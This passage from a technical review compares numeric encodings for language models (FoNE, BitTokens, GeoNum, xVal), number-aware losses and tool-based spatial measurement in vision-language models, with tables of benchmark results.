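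Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FoNE*, built in the Fourier features that Zhou and Fu had earlier found in pretrained models. Each number gets a cosine and a sine for every power of ten:

$$\left[\cos\frac{2\pi x}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{T}\right], \qquad T = 10,\ 100,\ 1000,\ \ldots$$

For 120, the remainder after division by 10 is 0, which gives an angle of 0°. The remainder after division by 100 is 20, or 72°, and after division by 1,000 it is 120, or 43.2°. The encoding therefore starts (1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (0.73, 0.68). Shorter periods encode the decimals. To output a number, the program takes two values per digit from the last hidden state and finds the digit whose point on the circle is closest. According to the *FoNE* project page, 12345.6789 takes five tokens in GPT-4, ten in Llama 2 and one with this encoding.

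Kreitner and colleagues' encoding, BitTokens, uses the 64-bit format in which computers store decimal numbers. For example, 120 equals 1.875 × 2⁶. The sign bit is 0 because 120 is positive. The format adds 1,023 to the exponent, 6, which gives 1,029, or 10000000101 in binary. The remaining 52 bits hold the fraction 0.875, which is ½ + ¼ + ⅛, so they are 111 followed by 49 zeros. Each bit becomes one entry in the vector, −1 or 1. A second set of bits holds the reciprocal, 1/120, because a network can divide by 120 by multiplying by 1/120.

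GeoNum, the encoding by Jin and colleagues, splits a number into entries that each hold one digit, with everything to its right as a decimal fraction. The number 3456.78 becomes 3.45678, 4.5678, 5.678 and 6.78, and 120 becomes 1.2, 2.0 and 0. The part after the decimal point also gets a position on a circle, so that 0.99 and 0.01 are neighbours. A small network, trained beforehand to reconstruct numbers from their encodings, turns these entries into a vector for the language model.

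### Which numbers end up close together

All four encodings represent a number's value, but they differ in which numbers they place close together. The table gives the distance from 800 to three other numbers, calculated from each formula before any learned layer changes it. The FoNE column assumes circles of radius 1, and the BitTokens column leaves out the reciprocal.

| Number | xVal, before scaling | FoNE | BitTokens, differing bits | GeoNum |
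|---|---|---|---|---|
| 799 | 1 | 0.62 | 6 | 13.4 |
| 790 | 10 | 0.62 | 4 | 9.0 |
| 700 | 100 | 0.62 | 5 | 1.0 |

xVal is the only encoding that puts 799 closest to 800. Jin and colleagues present GeoNum as preserving numerical distance, but it fails to do so whenever a digit rolls over. It encodes 799 as 7.99, 9.9 and 9, and 800 as 8, 0 and 0. A later layer can recover the numbers' order by giving most weight to the first entry, just as a linear probe can recover it from an ordinary model's hidden states.

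An encoder can also combine the two kinds of information. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) adds a term for size to the circles:

$$\mathrm{num}(x) = W\phi(x) + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\log_{10}(|x|+1)\big) + e_{\text{sign}}(x)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ holds the cosines and sines, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $e_{\text{sign}}$ indicates whether the number is positive or negative. The logarithm is almost the same for 799 and 800 but clearly different for 700.

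### Results in small models

If models mainly lacked a sense of which numbers are close, xVal should help most. Kreitner and colleagues compared the encodings by training a separate 117-million-parameter model on each, using arithmetic and web text together. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged over 29 powers of ten. For arithmetic, the table gives roughly the share of the 15 digits that a model got right before its first mistake. For sorting, it gives the share of lists that the model put in the right order.

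| Task | Three-digit chunks | Single digits | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 57.4% | 99.8% |
| Addition | 95.4% | 97.4% | 9.2% | 80.9% | 98.9% |
| Multiplication | 45.0% | 89.3% | 9.4% | 30.0% | 99.1% |
| Division | 52.2% | 68.1% | 9.3% | 27.5% | 98.9% |

xVal came last on every task, so nearness on the number line does not by itself give a model arithmetic. The score demands exact digits, though. A score of 9.2% on addition corresponds to a typical error of about 8%, which would be useless in accounting and quite good for judging the width of a room.

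FoNE did well on addition because adding two numbers only requires adding their angles. For multiplication, the network has to recover the digits, multiply them, carry and convert the result back into angles. Even when Kreitner and colleagues trained a model with FoNE on multiplication alone, it scored only 32.8%.

Zhou and Fu's team got much better results with a model of 38 million parameters. It reached 100% accuracy on more than 100,000 test problems in addition, subtraction and multiplication, and outperformed a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. It needed 1/64 as much data as a model using ordinary tokens to reach 99% accuracy on adding six-digit decimals. Kreitner and colleagues tested numbers across a very wide range, which may explain part of the conflict.

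BitTokens' lead also depends on how the model trains. In the results above, training began with easy problems and moved on to harder ones. Without that order, the multiplication score of BitTokens fell from 99.1% to 38.5%, below the 48.4% for single digits. Single digits also did far better at averaging a list (96.5% to 53.4%) when each model trained on that task alone. Kreitner and colleagues attribute this to the extra passes through the network, because a model that writes digit by digit can continue working between digits, while a model that writes one token has to finish in a single pass. However, BitTokens need fewer tokens, about 8 for an addition problem and its answer, compared with 49 for single digits.

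Jin and colleagues tested several encodings in a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on adding long decimals and on adversarial problems with decimal numbers. They counted how many results were within 5% and within 0.1% of the correct answer. NumeroLogic, the simplest scheme here, keeps the ordinary digits and writes the number of digits in front of them.

| Method | Addition, within 5% | Addition, within 0.1% | Adversarial, within 5% | Adversarial, within 0.1% |
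|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with ordinary tokens | 88% | 35% | 82% | 39% |
| NumeroLogic | 97% | 24% | 78% | 36% |
| xVal | 97% | 25% | 45% | 19% |
| FoNE | 99% | 32% | 38% | 15% |
| GeoNum | 98% | 52% | 74% | 45% |

GeoNum gave the most answers within 0.1% on both tests. At the looser tolerance, which matters more for estimating, the new encodings helped with addition, but ordinary tokens did best on the adversarial problems. Changing the encoding therefore has a much clearer benefit for precise answers than for approximate ones.

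### Adding size to ordinary tokens

Some researchers keep the digits and add a hint about size. Dutulescu and colleagues put a special token before each numeral and calculated its embedding from the value, so "14 apples" becomes the special token, 1, 4 and "apples". When the model writes a number, there is no value yet, so the model estimates the embedding from its hidden state and then writes the digits. Training has to cover both reading and writing numbers, which doubles the computation required.

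They trained GPT-2 from scratch on about 22 million problems with numbers of up to seven digits. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 68.7% with ordinary digits to 72.4%. Most of the gain came from multiplication (24.5% to 36.7%) and division with fractional answers (46.4% to 64.6%). NumeroLogic scored 63.3% overall, below ordinary digits. It helped with one- and two-digit numbers but hurt with numbers of five digits or more, so giving a model the length of each number does not reliably help.

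Chetverina proposes a more detailed label, a suffix on every group of three digits. The numeral 1234567 becomes 1m|234k|567, where m and k stand for millions and thousands. The scheme pads groups after the decimal point with zeros, so 9.11 becomes 9|.|110p and 9.9 becomes 9|.|900p. The larger number, 9.9, now has the larger group. The suffix would also fix the magnitude of the leading token, which depends on the numeral's length when digits are grouped from the left. The scheme needs at most 10,000 new tokens to cover 33 orders of magnitude, but Chetverina ran no experiments.

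The best evidence on estimation is older. Thawani and colleagues also tried other ways for BERT to fill in missing numbers. The most elaborate, from earlier work, changes the network to predict the order of magnitude and then a continuous value within it. They replaced this with a few new tokens, each standing for a range such as 100 to 1,000. The table gives the share of answers with the right order of magnitude.

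| Text | Ordinary tokens | One token per order of magnitude | Changed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 63.6% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Prices in financial news | 29.1% | 57.1% | 57.5% |
| Scientific articles | 68.0% | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Changing the vocabulary therefore matched changing the network, although the changed network still had the smaller average error on a logarithmic scale. Rewriting numerals in scientific notation was less successful, beating ordinary tokens only on scientific articles. The new tokens are crude, since every number from 100 to 1,000 gets the same one. Thawani and colleagues explain that leading digits in real text tend to be small, so a fixed value within each range is seldom far off.

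The gain was smaller for facts such as the volume of a tennis ball in cubic centimetres. After training on financial news, the models gave the right order of magnitude for 32% of such facts with the new tokens and 26% with ordinary ones, each with a margin of 5 points. This suggests that the ordinary vocabulary hinders rough estimates, at least in a model as small as BERT. No single encoding is best for everything, though, because a token for "hundreds" represents 799 and 800 identically.

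### Why leading models still split numerals

No current model with a known tokenizer replaces numerals with calculated vectors. The eight leading 2025 models that Kreitner and colleagues tested all split numerals into digits or groups of digits. The most similar methods are in specialised systems. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) feeds prices into a recommendation system as Fourier features. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) trains a model to predict a number from program code, and the model writes 72.5 as a plus sign, an exponent of −1 and the digits 7, 2 and 5.

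Before encoding numbers in general text, a program has to recognise which strings of digits are quantities. Phone numbers, dates and software versions look like numbers, and an encoder would give 9.11 the same vector whether it meant a decimal or a version. Kreitner and colleagues' program does not treat scientific notation as one value, because the notation itself may matter. The output also needs suitable precision. A price should be written as 2.50, but a value stored as a number does not record the final zero.

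Kreitner and colleagues list these as unsolved steps and tested BitTokens only in small models. They also do not know whether the encoding would help a large model remember numerical facts. A developer would have to settle these questions before training, and a calculator already prevents most arithmetic errors without changing the model. The main reason to make the effort is that doing long calculations in written steps takes a lot of computation.

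### Penalising distant numbers more

Ordinary training gives a model no credit for probability placed close to the right number. Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don't Guess*, proposed an added penalty called Number Token Loss. It comes in two versions. For one token with the correct value $V$, where the model gives probability $p_j$ to the token with value $V_j$, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{squared}} = \Big(V - \sum_j p_j V_j\Big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{distance}} = \sum_j p_j\,|V - V_j|$$

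The first version compares the correct value with the average of the model's predictions. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* points out that this loss can have several minima. If the correct value is 800, a model that gives 50% each to 700 and 900 gets no penalty, because its average is 800, although it never answers 800. The second version measures how far the probability has to move to reach the right answer, so the penalty is zero only when the model is certain of 800. The table applies both versions to the earlier example, in which two models give 800 a probability of 0.4.

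| Where the other 0.6 goes | Cross-entropy | Squared version | Distance version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 799 | 0.916 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.916 | 228,675 | 478 |

The documentation for the team's software, *ntloss* on PyPI, recommends multiplying the new penalty by 0.3 and adding it to cross-entropy. *DEL* (2026) argues that this method is conceptually equivalent to DIST²Loss, which compares the model's probabilities with a target distribution based on distance.

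Both of these penalties work on individual tokens, which causes problems when a numeral takes several. For example, if the answer is 800 and the model writes one digit at a time, 809 gets a penalty of 9 because its last digit is off by 9, while 900 gets a penalty of 1 because its first digit is off by 1, even though 809 is closer. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* describes a later method, Numeric Integrity Token Loss, which gives more weight to the leading digits. It also reconstructs the whole number from the predicted digits and penalises its distance from the truth.

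Dutulescu and colleagues report that Number Token Loss improves arithmetic compared with cross-entropy alone. Its effect on estimates of physical size is less clear. Penalizing numerical distance from the correct answer should help most with quantities that rarely appear in training, where cross-entropy has too few examples. It cannot supply a length that the model has failed to extract from a picture. Yuchi and colleagues added a probe's loss when training on number comparisons, which improved results by only a few points over ordinary fine-tuning.

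### Adding geometry to a vision-language model

Another approach, unlike the remedies above, changes the visual information the language model receives by adding a second network that specialises in three-dimensional structure. This network takes several photographs or video frames and estimates, in one pass, the depth at each pixel and the position of the camera. Its internal vectors therefore contain information about depth and position, and designers combine them with the visual tokens before or inside the language model. They then train the combined system on questions about space.

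VLM3R-7B, whose distance score rose sharply after spatial training, has such a component. It is unclear how much the added network contributed, because the model also received new training data. The Spatial-MLLM models, which use a similar design, still scored only about as well on distance as a constant guess.

### Measuring with tools

Tools make it easier to find the cause of an error, because researchers can replace one tool at a time. In September 2026, *Seeing Is Not Measuring* gave Qwen3.5, in its version with 4 billion parameters, a set of measuring programs and 401 questions about distances between objects from the rebuilt VSI-Bench. The model calls the programs in order:

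1. A detector finds each object in a video frame and draws a three-dimensional box around it, in metres, relative to the camera.
2. A second program uses the camera's recorded position to place both boxes in the same room coordinates.
3. A solver calculates the gap between their surfaces, and the model reports the result.

The solver takes the distance between the centres of the boxes, $c_a$ and $c_b$, and subtracts the part of it that lies inside each box, $r_a$ and $r_b$:

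$$d = \max\big(0,\ \lVert c_b - c_a \rVert - r_a - r_b\big)$$

The true gap between a television and a wall picture was 3.20 m. Their centres were 3.34 m apart, and the solver returned 3.05 m. The model passes only names such as "tv" to the programs, so it never handles the coordinates or does the arithmetic.

The researchers ran the same procedure with several detectors and with the true boxes from the room scans. Another version, without a 3D detector, found each object in the 2D image and took its distance from a depth-estimation program. The table gives mean relative accuracy (MRA) on a scale from 0 to 1.

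| Source of the measurements | Distance | Object size |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Flat detector and depth estimator | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| OVMono3D detector | 0.26 | – |
| Cube R-CNN detector | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| WildDet3D detector | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| True boxes | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| True boxes, without a language model | 0.97 | 1.00 |

With true boxes, the model scored only 0.03 lower than a script that ran the same programs, so choosing the steps and reporting the answer added little error, even for a small model. The remaining error came from the boxes. Three of the four automatic methods scored below the unaided model on distance, so a poor box was worse than none. The depth estimator was the most erratic, with a median error of 0.99 m but one answer wrong by more than 10 km.

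WildDet3D raised the distance score from 0.46 to 0.74 but hardly changed the size score. The researchers explain that the distance between two objects depends mostly on where their centres are, so a box that is somewhat too large has little effect on it. An object's size is the longest side of its box, and half of WildDet3D's boxes were wrong by more than 14.3% on that side. A volume estimate would include this kind of error in all three dimensions.

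The gain of 0.28 on distance probably overstates how much the tools help. The researchers used the true boxes to pick the frame in which each object was most visible, so the detector received one or two good frames while the unaided model had to search 16. The procedure also relied on recorded camera positions, which most videos lack, and on detectors trained on other rooms from the same collection of scans. The scores with true boxes don't depend on the choice of frame, so the conclusion that the error lies in reading lengths from images is better supported than the exact gain.

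Adding the focal length and related camera figures to the prompt lowered the distance score from 0.46 to 0.17. On direction questions, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 80.0% with true boxes, while a script got every question right. The model skipped the tools on 23% of these questions and guessed from the frames.

In *SpaceMCP*, Izhac, Yoshida and Clark (2026) describe a later system that does not need recorded camera positions. One program reconstructs the room in metres from ordinary video, and another finds the objects in it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite can then request sizes, distances and directions. To test whether the model needed to call programs at all, the researchers also wrote the same measurements into its prompt.

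| What Gemini received besides the video | VSI-Bench | MMSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.8 | 34.3 |
| Object positions as text | 61.9 | 14.8 |
| All sizes, distances and other facts as text | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| Programs it could call | 71.8 | 49.2 |

Gemini scored lower on MMSI-Bench when given coordinates as text than when given no geometry, which fits the trouble models have with coordinates elsewhere. Precomputed distances helped, but less than programs that returned only the figure the question required. Programs could also combine steps, such as working out which way a person faces before finding the direction of an object. The scores look like fractions with a denominator of 29, so each type of question probably had only about 29 examples, and small differences are weak evidence.

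The gain on distance was large in any case. Gemini scored 88.3 with the programs, while the best specially trained model scored 53.4. On VSI-Bench, Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters led Qwen3.5 with 9 billion by 6.8 points when neither used the programs. When both used them, the smaller model scored slightly higher, at 72.6 against 71.8.

Counting, which got no such help, scored 46.2, against 82.1 for a specially trained model, because the system had to decide whether chairs in different frames were the same chair and used a fixed distance of half a metre to do so. Errors in the reconstruction also pass unnoticed into every later result. The only safeguard is the last step, where the model can reject an implausible figure and its prior about the usual size of rooms and furniture is useful again.
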